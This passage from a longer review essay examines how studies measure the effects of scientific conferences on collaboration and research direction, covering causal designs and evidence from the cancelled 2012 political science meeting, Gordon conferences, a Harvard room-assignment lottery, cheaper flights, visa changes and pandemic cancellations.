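# Do conferences change research? The evidence on collaboration, the spread of ideas and research direction, and how to judge claims about AI safety meetings

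## What a conference might change, and how its effect can be measured

A scientific conference is a meeting, usually lasting a few days, at which researchers present work, much of it unpublished, and talk between sessions. Many of the people who organise, pay for or write about conferences believe that they change science. Zajdela, Abrams and colleagues, two of whom work for an American foundation that runs its own meetings, write of the role conferences play in "steering the direction of scientific endeavors". Funders commonly hold that conferences improve and spread academic work. A favourite example is James Watson, who heard Maurice Wilkins speak at a conference in Naples in 1951. *The Effect of Temporary Co-location on Knowledge Flows* (Tham, 2018) presents the encounter as the reason Watson moved to Cambridge and changed the direction of his research, which led to the double helix.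 But people who go to conferences already differ from people who stay at home, and Watson may have been about to change direction anyway. Economists and sociologists have spent the past decade or so trying to separate the effect of a meeting from what its participants would have done without it.

### Four outcomes

"Changing science" can refer to at least four different events, and the example of Ruth, a fictional biochemist, can illustrate them all. She studies how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, and in June she spends four days at a meeting on microbes.

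Over breakfast Ruth meets Tomas, a statistician, and eighteen months later they publish a paper together. Researchers usually detect a new collaboration like this by checking whether two people on an attendance list or printed programme later share a by-line, though a joint grant application also counts. Ruth may have changed nothing else about her work, and the paper may address the same resistance problem she was working on in May, with better statistics.

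On the second day Ruth hears a talk about a new way to image living cells, and she cites the speaker's paper in her next article. This is diffusion, the uptake of an idea by others, and it can happen even if she never talks to the speaker or writes a paper with him. Citations are an imperfect measure of learning, since Ruth could adopt the method without citing a source or cite the paper out of politeness, but anyone can count them.

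Suppose a conversation in a corridor persuades Ruth to drop resistance and study how bacteria form films on medical implants. Her research direction, meaning the mix of topics she works on, has changed. She can make the switch without a new co-author, and if she switched because she heard that a rival laboratory had already solved her problem, she may have no new paper to cite either. If she published three papers a year before and publishes three a year after, a count of her output will also miss the change. To see it, someone has to look at what the papers are about. Chai and Freeman (2019), in *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery*, counted how many subject keywords an attendee's later papers shared with the most frequent keywords in the attendees' earlier work. That number measures how close the later work is to the theme of the conference. It shows a change only if we also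 know how close the work was before.

A field's agenda is the set of questions that its researchers, funders and institutions consider worth working on. Suppose two funders and a journal editor leave Ruth's meeting convinced that the field has neglected implant infections, and within three years there are grants, a special issue and a professorship on the subject. The agenda has changed, even if Ruth goes on studying resistance. It can also stay the same when individuals change direction, for example if Ruth and ten others switch to implants while eleven people switch away from them.

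People who talk about conferences easily move from claims about one of these outcomes to claims about another. Emma Zajdela, the first author of a study of how collaborations form at meetings, says in Northwestern University's *Are conferences worth the time and money* (2022) that the way organisers design a conference can affect which collaborations form "and, by extension," the direction of scientific inquiry. That is a reasonable guess, since collaborators have to choose a topic, but it is a separate claim. In the case of Ruth and Tomas's paper on resistance, the conference affected collaboration but not the direction of research. *One for all and all for one* (2022) separately examines the part a conference plays in a researcher's publication impact, collaborative links and choice of topics.

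New collaborations formed at a conference may replace others, so the total may rise by less than the number of new partnerships, or not at all. If Ruth has time for only one joint paper, she may write it with Tomas instead of a colleague down the hall. It therefore matters whether a study counts only collaborations among the people at the meeting or all the collaborations its participants have anywhere. Chai and Freeman count both.

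### Selection and the counterfactual

The effect of the June meeting on Ruth is the difference between what she did afterwards and what she would have done if the meeting had not taken place. Nobody can observe what she would have done, which is called the counterfactual, so every study of conferences has to find a substitute for it.

Comparing attendees with people who stayed at home is a poor way to measure a conference's effect because of selection. People who attend, or papers that a committee accepts, already differ from the rest. Chai and Freeman studied the Gordon Research Conferences, week-long meetings of roughly 80 to 150 scientists at remote sites. Scientists apply with an abstract, and an organising committee decides whom to accept. Committees may favour productive applicants. Applicants may already be looking for collaborators, or may want to spend a week with the ones they have.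 Any of these could lead attendees to write more joint papers than non-attendees even if the meeting had no effect. Chai and Freeman had hoped to compare accepted scientists who came with accepted scientists who did not, but they could not get the data because of the organiser's privacy concerns. That comparison would have accounted for the committee's choices but not for the scientists' own.

People at a conference also choose talks that interest them, and those present the papers they were most likely to cite anyway. For this reason, Teplitskiy, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Does anyone learn anything new at conferences?*, avoid comparing talks that people had marked as interesting with talks they had not.

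Measuring a conference's effect also requires specifying what would have happened without it. If the June meeting had not taken place, Ruth might have met Tomas at another in September. Teplitskiy and colleagues point out that the alternative to hearing a talk has changed, because authors now post preprints (papers made public before a journal accepts them) and organisers stream sessions. People increasingly choose between attending and reading or watching online. A talk might have a large effect compared with never learning of the work, but a small one compared with reading the preprint.

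### Five designs and what each takes on trust

The simplest design is a before-and-after comparison, which counts Ruth's new co-authors in the two years before the meeting and the two years after. This assumes that nothing would have changed without the meeting. That is rarely a safe assumption, because scientists gain and lose collaborators as their careers go on, whole fields become more collaborative, and budgets rise and fall. The comparison is also biased if it includes only attendees who had never written with another attendee, since their count starts at zero and can only stay there or rise.

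A matched comparison sets each attendee beside a similar person who did not attend. Chai and Freeman first looked for non-attendees whose papers over the previous five years had the same leading subject keywords, then narrowed the candidates by years of experience, publications, collaborations and citations, and kept the closest one or two. In *Like Stars*, Baruffaldi and Poege (2024) study whether companies learn from conferences, and they match papers instead of people. They compare a paper at a conference where a company took part with papers from other conferences of similar subject, quality and year. Matching assumes that the analyst has accounted for everything that affects both attendance and the outcome. But databases that record how many papers Ruth has written don't show that she was restless and wanted new colleagues, and Chai and Freeman concede that their matched groups could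 still differ in such wishes.

Difference-in-differences combines the two by subtracting the change in a comparable unaffected group from the change in the affected group over the same period. The figures below come from an invented example in which 1,000 researchers attended a meeting, 1,000 similar researchers did not, and a large funder stopped paying for joint projects halfway through the period.

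| Invented figures: share publishing with a new co-author | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees | 20% | 16% | −4 points |
| Non-attendees | 18% | 10% | −8 points |
| Difference-in-differences | | | +4 points |

After the meeting, new co-authorship fell from 20% to 16% among attendees and from 18% to 10% among non-attendees, who went through the same cut. If the attendees' share had also fallen by eight points, it would have been 12%, so the estimated effect of the meeting is plus four points. Looking only at the attendees would suggest that the meeting did harm. Comparing the two groups only afterwards gives plus six points, which is too high because attendees were already two points ahead before the meeting.

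Published studies usually get the same number from a regression, which in its simplest form is

Outcome = starting level + λ × After + β × (After × Attended) + error

where After equals 1 in the later period and 0 in the earlier one, and Attended equals 1 for attendees. In the invented case λ, the change that everybody experienced, is −8, and β, the extra change for attendees, is +4. An attendee's share afterwards is then 20 − 8 + 4 = 16. The regression form lets the analyst add controls, such as how much each person was publishing at the time.

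This comparison assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the meeting. If the funder had mostly supported the kind of scientist who stays at home, attendees might have lost only four points even without the meeting, and its true effect would be zero. Analysts check whether the groups moved together in earlier years, which makes the assumption more believable but doesn't prove it. de Leon and McQuillin (2020), in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, explain that their assumption would fail if the quality of papers dropped in the crucial year at one series of meetings but not at the series they compare it with. The comparison is most persuasive when it rests on a natural experiment, in which an outside event determines who is exposed to a meeting, regardless of their prospects. The standard example is the hurricane that cancelled a large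 political science meeting in 2012.

An instrumental variable changes the chance of attending but is assumed to affect the outcome in no other way. Baruffaldi and Poege use direct flights between a scientist's home city and the venue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of researchers with a direct flight attend and 10% of those without one do, and that 14% of the first group and 13% of the second later find a new co-author. The direct flight led 20 more people in every 100 to attend and raised co-authorship by one percentage point across all 100. If it affected co-authorship only through attendance, those 20 people account for the whole increase, and the average effect on them is 1 divided by 0.20, or five percentage points. This estimate is for people whose attendance depended on the flight. It may not hold for those who would have attended anyway, such as a keynote speaker.

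No data can fully confirm the assumption that the instrument works through attendance alone. Chai and Freeman use distance to the venue as an instrument, but they suggest that scientists who live nearby may help to organise the meeting and that visitors may stay on to work with these local scientists. If so, living nearby affects both the chance of going and what a person gets out of the meeting, and the arithmetic above overstates the effect of attendance. They also use years of experience as an instrument, which looks harder to defend, since the rate at which scientists take on new co-authors could easily vary with seniority whether or not they attend.

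Assigning people to groups by a fair lottery makes the groups alike on average in everything, including restlessness and ambition. De Leon and McQuillin say the ideal test for conference papers would be to randomise which papers a meeting accepts, but few programme committees would welcome that. In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues randomised who shared a room at a symposium. About 400 researchers interested in a Harvard grant for medical imaging had to attend, and a lottery assigned them to breakout rooms, where they spent 90 minutes looking at one another's posters. Pairs of researchers who shared a room can then be compared with pairs who did not. Because everyone attended, the experiment measures the effect of sharing a room, but not the effect of attending a symposium rather than staying in the laboratory.

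Even when people are assigned by lottery, measuring the effect requires assuming that one person's assignment does not alter another person's result. Suppose Ruth and Tomas share a room and agree to work together, and Tomas therefore turns down Li, who was in the room next door. The same-room pairs have gained a collaboration and the different-room pairs have lost one, so the gap between them widens by two while the total number of collaborations stays the same. Not every assignment is random, either. *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation* (2026) analyses the Scialog meetings, run by the Research Corporation for Science Advancement, where the organisers assign participants to discussion groups. How closely such groups approximate an experiment depends on the rule the organisers followed.

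### Reading the size of an effect

In the invented table, the meeting raised the share with a new co-author to 16%, from the 12% that would have had one anyway. This is a rise of four percentage points (16 minus 12) and a relative increase of one third (4 divided by 12). Both descriptions are correct, but press releases will tend to use the larger one.

The relative and absolute increases differ much more when the outcome is rare, as it is when a study counts pairs of people. A meeting of 400 contains 79,800 possible pairs (400 × 399 ÷ 2), and nearly all of them will never write anything together. If a meeting raised the chance for each pair from 0.2% to 0.3%, again invented figures, the relative increase would be 50%. The absolute increase would be only 0.1 percentage points, but that would still mean about 80 extra collaborations. Readers therefore need the starting rate to interpret a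 relative increase, and the number of pairs to interpret a rate per pair.

The average effect also depends on whether it covers everyone invited or only those who attended. Suppose a lottery invites 100 people to a meeting and 80 turn up. Afterwards, 16% of those invited have a new co-author, against 12% of those who lost the draw. The four-point gap is the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of being invited, whether or not people attended. If the invitation did nothing for the 20 who stayed away, the average effect on the 80 who came was 4 divided by 0.80, or five points. This is the same division as with the flights, with the invitation as the instrument.

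Dropping the 20 absentees and comparing only those who came with those who lost the draw would bring back selection bias, because the people who skip a meeting are unlikely to be a random sample of those invited. Absence is common enough to matter. In the Harvard experiment, 41 of the 435 invited applicants did not attend. Campos, Leon and McQuillin, in *Lost in the Storm*, use printed programmes that do not show which of a paper's authors made the trip. They therefore treat everyone listed as a participant, and note that counting people who stayed at home may make a conference's effect look smaller than it was. An organiser, who can only send invitations, may care most about the intention-to-treat figure, while Ruth, who is deciding whether to buy a ticket, would want the effect of attending.

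## New co-authorships after a meeting

The American Political Science Association cancelled its 2012 annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to open on 30 August, because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. The association had already published the programme, which listed roughly 4,200 people with their sessions and universities. The storm's path was unrelated to which political scientists were looking for a co-author that summer.

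### The comparison with the Midwest meeting

Campos and colleagues asked whether people in the 2012 programme went on to write together less often than they otherwise would have. They used a difference-in-differences design, and their unaffected group was the annual meeting of the Midwest Political Science Association, a four-day event of similar size and almost identical format. Its 2012 edition took place in April, months before the hurricane. The data cover the 2009 to 2012 editions of both meetings.

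The eight programmes list 17,467 people, which gives about 86 million pairs of people on the same programme. To find which pairs later wrote together, the researchers searched 113,895 working papers on a server where social scientists post drafts, and 199,692 articles in journals of political science and neighbouring fields. They matched people by name, and because different people can share a name, they checked by hand every joint paper that involved any of 493 ambiguous names.

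A paper that comes out three months after a conference was almost certainly under way before it, so they counted only later papers. For working papers they used a two-year window that opens one year after each meeting, and for journal articles the third and fourth calendar years after it. For the cancelled meeting, this meant working papers from September 2013 to August 2015 and articles from 2015 and 2016. They excluded pairs who were due to present a paper together at the meeting, because the conference might help that paper get published without creating a new collaboration.

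These choices are sensible, but they have drawbacks. The researchers point out that the exclusion hides any effect on existing teams who come home with an idea for another project. The fixed windows also count some late collaborations as lost, such as when two people who would have met in New Orleans met a year later and published together in 2017.

### How much collaboration disappeared

A random pair at the association's 2009 meeting had about a six in 100,000 chance of later writing together. Simple subtraction on these pair rates gives a loss of 76 pairs from the 2012 cancellation. Across the eight meetings, 15.6% of participants later wrote with somebody else from the same programme, and the regression estimate is that the cancellation lowered this share by 2.4 percentage points. That is about 100 of the 4,203 people named in the 2012 programme.

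Campos and colleagues describe this 2.4-point difference both as a fall of about 16% from the usual rate and as an 18% gain from holding a conference, measured against the rate of about 13.2% that would hold without one. (In the abstract of an earlier working paper, they gave the fall itself as 18%.) The standard error of 0.88 points implies a 95% range from about 0.7 to 4.1 points, so the evidence that the meeting mattered is much stronger than the evidence on how much.

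The researchers then split the later collaborations by the kind of co-author. They repeated all their analyses for "sure participants", the 69% who appear as a sole author, a session chair or a discussant, because some of the people listed may not have attended.

| Later wrote with another participant who was... | Usual share | Change after cancellation, everyone | Change, sure participants only |
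|---|---|---|---|
| anyone in the programme | 15.6% | −2.4* | −2.4* |
| from the same institution | 5.8% | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| from a different institution | 12.1% | −2.2* | −2.7* |
| in the same session | 1.8% | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| in the same theme | 4.9% | −2.5* | −1.2 |
| in a different theme | 12.8% | −1.2 | −1.9 |
| an existing co-author | 3.4% | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| a new co-author | 14.1% | −1.9* | −1.6 |

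Changes are in percentage points. An asterisk marks estimates that differ from zero at the 5% level, meaning that if there were no effect, chance would produce an estimate that large less than one time in twenty. The overall effect is the same size among sure participants, so it does not come from people who were listed on a paper but did not attend. In this restricted sample, the effect on new co-authors shrinks a little and is no longer significant, and the effect on people in the same theme halves.

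The loss between institutions is reliable in both columns. Within institutions the researchers found no reliable effect, as one would expect, since colleagues in the same department can talk without travelling to New Orleans. Theme also seems to matter. The meeting had 52 main themes, each covering a broad subject, and among all participants the cancellation halved the chance of writing with somebody from one's own theme. But the researchers found no effect for people in the same session, nor for presenters paired with their own discussant or chair. This seems to conflict with the Harvard lottery, in which sharing a room raised the chance of a joint grant application. One possible reason is that people in a panel session listen to talks, while the Harvard participants could discuss one another's posters. The same-session estimate is also small and the outcome rare, so the study could have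 missed a modest effect.

Two other events could have affected the result. More than a thousand academics had signed a petition to boycott the meeting because Louisiana did not recognise same-sex marriages. Only 30 of them had registered, and the researchers found no sign that the signatories had gone to the Midwest meeting instead. The cancellation also stopped the job interviews that the association runs alongside the conference. If that had pushed young scholars out of academia, they would have written less with everybody, even if missing the conference itself had no effect. But the share of candidates who found academic posts that year matched the years before and after.

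Checks of this sort cannot remove the limitation that the storm cancelled only one meeting. The standard errors treat participants as independent observations, but anything else specific to the 2012 group would have affected them all and become part of the estimate. Campos and colleagues did compare the participants' earlier publications and collaborations with those of previous years' participants and found no systematic change.

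### Lost pairs are not lost papers

Campos and colleagues' figure of 76 counts pairs of co-authors, but Times Higher Education reported it in April 2017 as the number of political science papers lost to the storm. According to the article, the participants should have produced 624 joint papers and published only 548. Three participants who write one article together make three pairs, while two people who write four articles together make one. The search for collaborations also included working papers, so a pair could count without publishing in a journal.

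Even an exact count of missing joint papers would not show how much research went unwritten, since people who never met because of the cancellation may have written with other colleagues instead. To check this, the researchers estimated how the cancellation changed each participant's published output. The figures below are papers or co-authors per person, and the p-value in brackets is the probability of an estimate at least that far from zero if the true effect were zero. The right-hand column leaves out people who appeared at both associations' meetings in the same year, since their output would otherwise count on both sides of the comparison.

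| Change after the cancellation | All participants | Participants at only one of the two meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers | −0.010 (0.62) | −0.029 (0.46) |
| Co-authored papers | −0.005 (0.74) | −0.015 (0.62) |
| ...with another participant | −0.024 (0.13) | −0.039 (0.12) |
| ...with nobody from the meeting | +0.018 (0.19) | +0.024 (0.27) |
| New co-authors, from anywhere | +0.016 (0.50) | +0.008 (0.85) |
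| New co-authors from the meeting | −0.025 (0.07) | −0.056 (0.005) |

Participants wrote fewer papers with others from the cancelled meeting and more with people outside it. Among all participants, the gain offsets about three quarters of the loss. The number of new co-authors did not fall, though fewer of them came from the meeting. This pattern fits displacement, but the only clear result in the table is the fall in new co-authors from the meeting. The estimate for all published papers is compatible with anything from a loss of 0.05 papers per person to a gain of 0.03. Campos and colleagues correctly remark that the effect of one missed conference would be hard to see in a whole publication record. The data therefore do not show that the cancellation reduced research output, but they cannot rule out a small reduction.

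Even if conferences mostly change who writes with whom, the new partnerships might be better ones. Among the 3,828 pairs that published together, those from the cancelled meeting published in journals ranked about five places lower in a list of 149. They were also nine percentage points less likely to publish in a journal in the top quarter by impact factor, which measures how often a journal's articles are cited. The drop is clearest for new co-authors and for pairs at different institutions, although the difference between these groups and the rest was not statistically significant.

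Campos and colleagues considered two explanations. A conference may introduce people to better-suited partners, or it may give existing co-authors time together to improve their work. If time together were the cause, cancellation should have done the most harm to scheduled papers with at least two authors who were sure to attend. They found no such difference, but only 59 published papers fit this description, so the test of journal quality could have missed a large effect.

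To test the matching explanation, they measured clustering, the tendency of a person's co-authors to write with one another as well. They estimate that the cancellation increased clustering, but the effect is significant only among people who attended just one association's meeting (p = 0.04), not in the full sample (p = 0.11). They therefore favor the explanation that meetings let people find co-authors outside their own circle, which the evidence weakly supports. The cancellation also reduced the chance that others would cite the papers, as de Leon and McQuillin found with the same event.

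### Small meetings with a chosen guest list

A Gordon Research Conference has a much narrower focus than a political science convention with 52 themes. A hundred or so people who all study one subject, such as cell death, spend a week at a small college in New Hampshire. Chai and Freeman digitised attendance lists from 15 of these conferences in biology, held between 1992 and 1995, and identified 1,254 attendees in a database of biomedical papers. They compared them with 2,016 matched scientists who had not attended, following both groups from five years before the meeting to five years after. For non-attendees, the outcome was the number of papers they wrote with people who had been at the conference.

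In Chai and Freeman's full sample, attendees' joint papers with all colleagues, wherever they had met them, rose by 2.1% relative to non-attendees, and their joint papers with other attendees fell by 1.8%. Neither figure differs reliably from zero. The gains that Chai and Freeman emphasise appear when they divide the sample by whether people had previously written with anybody at the conference. Attendance raised collaboration with other attendees by 9.4% for people who had not, and by 19.5% for people who had.

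For someone with few or no joint papers, the estimated rise of 9.4% means roughly a tenth of an extra joint paper per year. It cannot mean 9.4% more than before, because people without earlier ties all started at zero. The regression uses the logarithm of one plus the number of joint papers, which keeps those zeros in the data. The raw data are similar, with the average number of papers with other attendees rising from zero to about 0.2. Chai and Freeman infer that roughly one attendee in five ended up collaborating, but the average would also be 0.2 if one in ten had written two papers each.

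The 19.5% figure for people with earlier ties mostly reflects a decline among comparable scientists who stayed at home. Their collaboration with conference participants fell by about 17%, while attendees' barely changed. This suggests that a meeting keeps old partnerships from fading, and Chai and Freeman say that scientists with collaborators at the conference were more likely to go in order to see them.

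The timing is a problem for this figure. In the paper's description of the yearly averages for this group, attendees and non-attendees look alike for the first three years of the sample, then attendees pull ahead over the next three. The sample starts five years before the conference, so the gap seems to open before the conference took place. We would see the same pattern if people attended because a collaboration was already picking up.

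It is also strange that collaboration among attendees rises in both halves of the sample but falls slightly in the whole sample. This is probably because the models differ. For people without earlier ties, Chai and Freeman drop the years before the meeting, where every value is zero, and compare attendees with non-attendees only afterwards. The 9.4% is therefore not a difference-in-differences estimate, and it depends heavily on the instruments.

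### Do the instruments hold up?

Chai and Freeman used three variables to predict who would attend: distance from the venue, experience (years since first publication), and similarity to the average attendee. Together these predict attendance strongly, well above the usual threshold. For people without earlier ties, nearly all the predictive power comes from distance, and for people with earlier ties, most of it comes from experience. The 9.4% estimate therefore depends mainly on the distance variable, and the 19.5% estimate on experience.

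Distance is the most plausible of the three, since a long trip puts people off and scientists rarely choose where to live based on where a future Gordon conference will be held. But all 15 meetings were in New England or California, six of them at one college in Plymouth, New Hampshire, and both regions have many biologists. A scientist in Boston lives near the venue and many of the attendees, and so is more likely to write with one of them whether or not either goes to New Hampshire. Chai and Freeman acknowledge that organisers do not choose venues at random. They tried a separate adjustment for Plymouth and got similar results. This shows that the Plymouth site does not drive the estimate, but living near other attendees could still bias it.

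Experience is suspect because seniority probably affects collaboration whether or not a scientist goes to a meeting. Chai and Freeman's own results suggest this too. More senior scientists were more likely to attend, but junior attendees formed far more ties with other participants.

Similarity to the average attendee is the hardest instrument to justify. Chai and Freeman counted how many of each person's six characteristics fell in the middle half of the sample. The six include experience, past number of collaborations and past number of collaborators. Past collaboration is one of the best predictors of later collaboration, so the instrument includes something very close to the outcome. Chai and Freeman justify it by arguing that scientists who resemble the average could as easily have gone to some other event. That explains why people attend, but it does not show that similarity affects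 co-authorship only through attendance. Similarity also barely predicts attendance, and the relationship changes sign for people with earlier ties.

The instruments lower the estimate considerably. Without them, attendees with no earlier ties appear to collaborate with other participants more than ten times as often as matched non-attendees. Chai and Freeman take the drop as a sign that the instruments remove some of the selection. That is probably right, but the smaller estimate may still be biased. Chai and Freeman concede that part of the pattern reflects the conference as a "pathway" and not a purely causal effect.

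### Who gained, and whether the work changed direction

Chai and Freeman also compared attendees with one another. Those within ten years of their first publication were 64% more likely than senior attendees to form ties with fellow attendees. A one-standard-deviation increase in earlier joint papers with other participants was associated with 117% more new joint papers, and an equal increase in distance from the venue with 9% fewer. Having cited other attendees before, or having been cited by them, was associated with 19% fewer new collaborations, perhaps because people can know each other's work well without wanting to work together.

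These comparisons show who collaborated most after a conference, which may differ from who gained most by going. A young biologist building a laboratory would be finding new co-authors that year anyway. To measure who gained most, Chai and Freeman would have needed to compare attendees with non-attendees separately for junior and senior researchers, and then compare the two gaps.

They also hypothesize in their introduction that attending a conference influences the direction of a scientist's later publications, but they did not test this against people who stayed at home. They report their count of shared subject keywords only for the comparison among attendees, where it rises with earlier citation ties (10% for one standard deviation) and with similarity to the average attendee (8%). Earlier co-authorship and career stage make no detectable difference. So attendees who were already close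 to the theme of the conference went on writing papers close to it, which could happen even if the conference influenced nobody.

The 18 life scientists Chai and Freeman interviewed did describe being influenced. A British molecular biologist recalled that a Harvard speaker's talk on a quite different subject made a few new experiments seem worthwhile. Chai and Freeman's advice to managers, that conferences affect the later direction of research, is based on this kind of testimony, not on their regressions.

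### Cheaper flights and easier visas

A conference brings people together for a few days. If the cost of meeting in person limits collaboration, cheaper travel should increase it too. In *How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?*, Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé (2020) studied what happened when Southwest Airlines, a low-cost American carrier, opened new routes. Collaboration between chemists at either end of a new route rose by about 50%, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *More Affordable Travel Alters Chemistry of Collaborations* (2018). The abstract of Catalini and colleagues' working paper gives a range, an increase of between 0.3 and 1.1 times. In an earlier version, they found the largest response among younger scientists and among those more productive than their local peers.

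These effects are large compared with 16%, but a new air route is a much bigger change than a missed conference. It makes every trip between two cities cheaper for years, including trips for laboratory visits, seminars and follow-up meetings. The study supports the general idea that meeting in person still matters for joint work, and the response of younger scientists fits what Chai and Freeman saw at the Gordon conferences. We can't tell from it what share of the extra collaboration began at a conference. It also assumes that Southwest didn't pick cities whose chemists were about to work together more anyway.

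From December 2023, China let citizens of a growing list of countries enter without a visa. *How Visa-Free Policies Fuel International Research Collaboration* (Cai, Liu and Wang, 2025) compares monthly counts of preprints with both Chinese and foreign authors for 15 countries that joined the list by July 2024 and 66 that had no such arrangement. Its main estimate is a rise of roughly 14% (0.134 on a scale close to a logarithm). The rise was larger for distant countries and for countries with less research output.

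There are three reasons to be cautious about this result. Half of the country-months had at most one joint preprint, and percentage changes are unreliable with counts that small. The increase is also already significant in the first month after the change. Researchers seldom meet, plan a study, carry it out and post it within a month, so the early rise probably reflects work already in progress or something else that was improving between the countries, such as diplomatic relations. Finally, the researchers repeat the analysis with a life sciences preprint server and report the same coefficient, standard error and fit as in the main analysis, to three decimal places. A copying mistake seems more likely than such an exact match between two different sets of papers.

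Cai and colleagues also conclude that conferences partly substitute for the visits that visa-free travel makes possible. They counted the conference papers that Chinese and foreign authors wrote together each month, without observing who attended which conference, and found the visa effect slightly weaker where there were more of these papers. The estimate is −0.002 and significant only at the 10% level. They argue that conference deadlines push co-authors towards online calls instead of long flights. If so, the result concerns how people write conference papers and offers almost no evidence on whether attending a conference replaces another trip.

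### Meetings lost to the pandemic

The American Physical Society cancelled what was then the world's largest physics conference shortly before it was due to open in Colorado on 2 March 2020, and other organisers soon did the same. In Times Higher Education's *Conference cancellations could have ‘big impact’ on research*, Ben McQuillin, who co-wrote the hurricane study, warned that virtual meetings do not fully replace talking face to face. He expected fewer collaborations between people at different institutions and outside each other's networks, the same drop his team had found after 2012.

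The pandemic cancelled far more meetings than Hurricane Isaac did, but it is a much worse experiment on conferences because it also closed laboratories and schools, stopped ordinary travel and moved thousands of scientists to work on one virus. *Loss of New Ideas* (2021) analyses a January 2021 survey in which scientists who did not work on COVID-19 reported an average of about 4.4 new collaborators in 2019 and 2.2 in 2020. Those who did work on it reported about the same number in both years. Both groups lost their conferences, so missing conferences alone cannot explain the halving. Scientists with an urgent shared problem evidently found collaborators in other ways.

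Publication records show a different pattern from the survey. With data from January 2018 to December 2020 and a difference-in-differences design, *Pandemics are catalysts of scientific novelty* (2020) links the outbreak to more collaboration between first-time co-authors and less between countries. *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact* (2025) reports that collaborations spread over a wider area after the pandemic and that others cited the resulting papers less often. None of the three studies separates the effect of conferences from everything else that changed, so they can't confirm or contradict the hurricane estimate. They also cover different people, which affects their averages because the pandemic could bring an immunologist into a vaccine consortium while closing the archive a historian relied on.

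Evidence from computer science would also be useful, since most of the evidence on conferences themselves comes from political scientists and biologists. In 2016 the Upjohn Institute, an American employment research organisation, funded a project to estimate the causal effect of conferences on careers in computer science, physics and mathematics, using data on attendance, publications and patents. Upjohn Institute's *Knowledge and Networking in Professional Labor Markets* (2016) lists two products, both versions of a paper on a different subject, biased beliefs and entry into scientific careers.

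The pandemic is more useful as evidence where the same organisers ran the same kind of meeting both in person and online. The Scialog conferences moved online in 2020, and Emma Zajdela and her colleagues already had records of who had shared a room with whom at 12 of the in-person meetings. Zajdela called the switch "a rare natural experiment", according to ScienceBlog. Before making the comparison, her team expected the virtual meetings to be worse at forming new collaborations.

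## Assigned small groups, and meeting in person or online

Comparing online and in-person meetings is only worthwhile if putting two scientists in the same discussion makes them more likely to work together. *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation* cites a 2015 survey in which about one in six collaborators who worked in different places had met at a conference. But people at most conferences choose whom they talk to, so a survey can't show whether the organisers could have produced other collaborations by seating them differently. The Harvard and Scialog meetings provide better evidence on this because their organisers assigned the seating.

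### A lottery for rooms

The Harvard symposium took place on three evenings early in 2012. Harvard's centre for clinical research was offering up to $800,000, mostly in grants of $50,000, for projects that applied advanced imaging to unsolved medical problems. A team could apply only if at least one member had attended. Each evening, the lottery split attendees among four rooms of 28 to 43 people. Each poster described the research problem, why it mattered and what the project needed to succeed. Half the room stood by their posters while the other half walked round, and then they swapped.

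Boudreau and colleagues tried to ensure that the rooms differed only in who was in them. After the event, every participant received a booklet with the posters and contact details of everybody from all three nights, so they could look up people from other rooms as easily as people from their own. Reviewers did not see the names on the applications, so nobody could win favour by teaming up with someone from the event.

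Of the 6,702 pairs who shared a room, 19 applied for a grant together. Of the 19,962 pairs who came on the same night but were in different rooms, 33 did. Boudreau and colleagues report these rates as 0.28% and 0.16%, an increase of 0.12 percentage points, or 75%. At the different-room rate, the same-room pairs would have produced 11 joint applications, so sharing a room accounts for about eight more. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few joint applications. Its standard error of 0.07 points gives a 95% range from just below zero to about 0.26 points, and in the main regressions the effect is significant only at the 10% level.

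Boudreau and colleagues found that the effect was especially strong for researchers in the same clinical area, such as two neurologists. Their published counts and averages make it possible to work out the rates for both kinds of pair:

| Pairs who applied together | Same room | Different rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Same clinical area | 11 of about 820 (1.3%) | 9 of about 2,380 (0.4%) |
| Different clinical areas | 8 of about 5,880 (0.14%) | 24 of about 17,590 (0.14%) |

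The whole increase came from people in the same clinical area. Neurologists who met other neurologists applied with them more often, but meeting an oncologist didn't make a neurologist more likely to apply with him. Sharing a room also didn't favour pairs of an imaging expert and a clinician, the combination the grants were meant to encourage. Such pairs made up about half of all possible pairs, and about half of the collaborating pairs in both groups. These numbers are small enough that a few more applications would change the results, but they don't suggest that putting people from different backgrounds in the same room is enough to make them work together.

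The experiment also does not show how many of the eight extra collaborations replaced others. Boudreau and colleagues argue that displacement among participants was negligible, because collaborations were rare and researchers could join any number of applications as co-investigators. But every application needed at least two people, and two thirds of the 224 applications included only one person from the symposium, so their other members came from outside it. The pair counts do not show whether breakout-room partners replaced these outside partners.

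Everybody worked at Harvard or its hospitals, so any two participants could easily meet again. Boudreau and colleagues consider this a best case for finding collaborators, and infer that scientists elsewhere have even more trouble finding suitable partners. But in an earlier version of the study, *Colocation and Scientific Collaboration* (2012), Boudreau, Ganguli and colleagues warned that the result may be less informative about conferences, because no pair worked more than a cab ride apart. At an international meeting, people may learn more from an encounter but find it harder to follow up.

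### What the participants published afterwards

A grant application is an early stage of a collaboration. To see what came of the encounters, Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering serendipity*, tracked what 306 participants in the same symposium published between 2013 and 2018. Electronic badges had recorded these participants' conversations. A badge registered contact when it faced another within a metre, and the researchers counted contacts of at least a minute.

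Lane and colleagues' correlations imply that about 17% of same-room pairs talked for that long, against about 5% of pairs in different rooms. In a room of 33, each person would have spoken to about five others. Pairs with similar specialties or publications were only slightly more likely to talk. Sharing a room was therefore a fairly weak form of contact, though stronger than sitting through the same panel, for which the 2012 cancellation study found no effect.

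Lane and colleagues measured three outcomes for each pair of participants. Knowledge transfer was the share of the pair's later subject keywords that one of them had used before the symposium and the other had not. Knowledge creation was the number of papers they wrote together, and knowledge diffusion was how often they cited each other's separate papers. On average, sharing a room had no reliable effect on any of the three. The estimate for joint papers was a fall of 0.007 per pair, with a standard error twice that size, so the extra grant applications did not lead to a detectable increase in joint papers.

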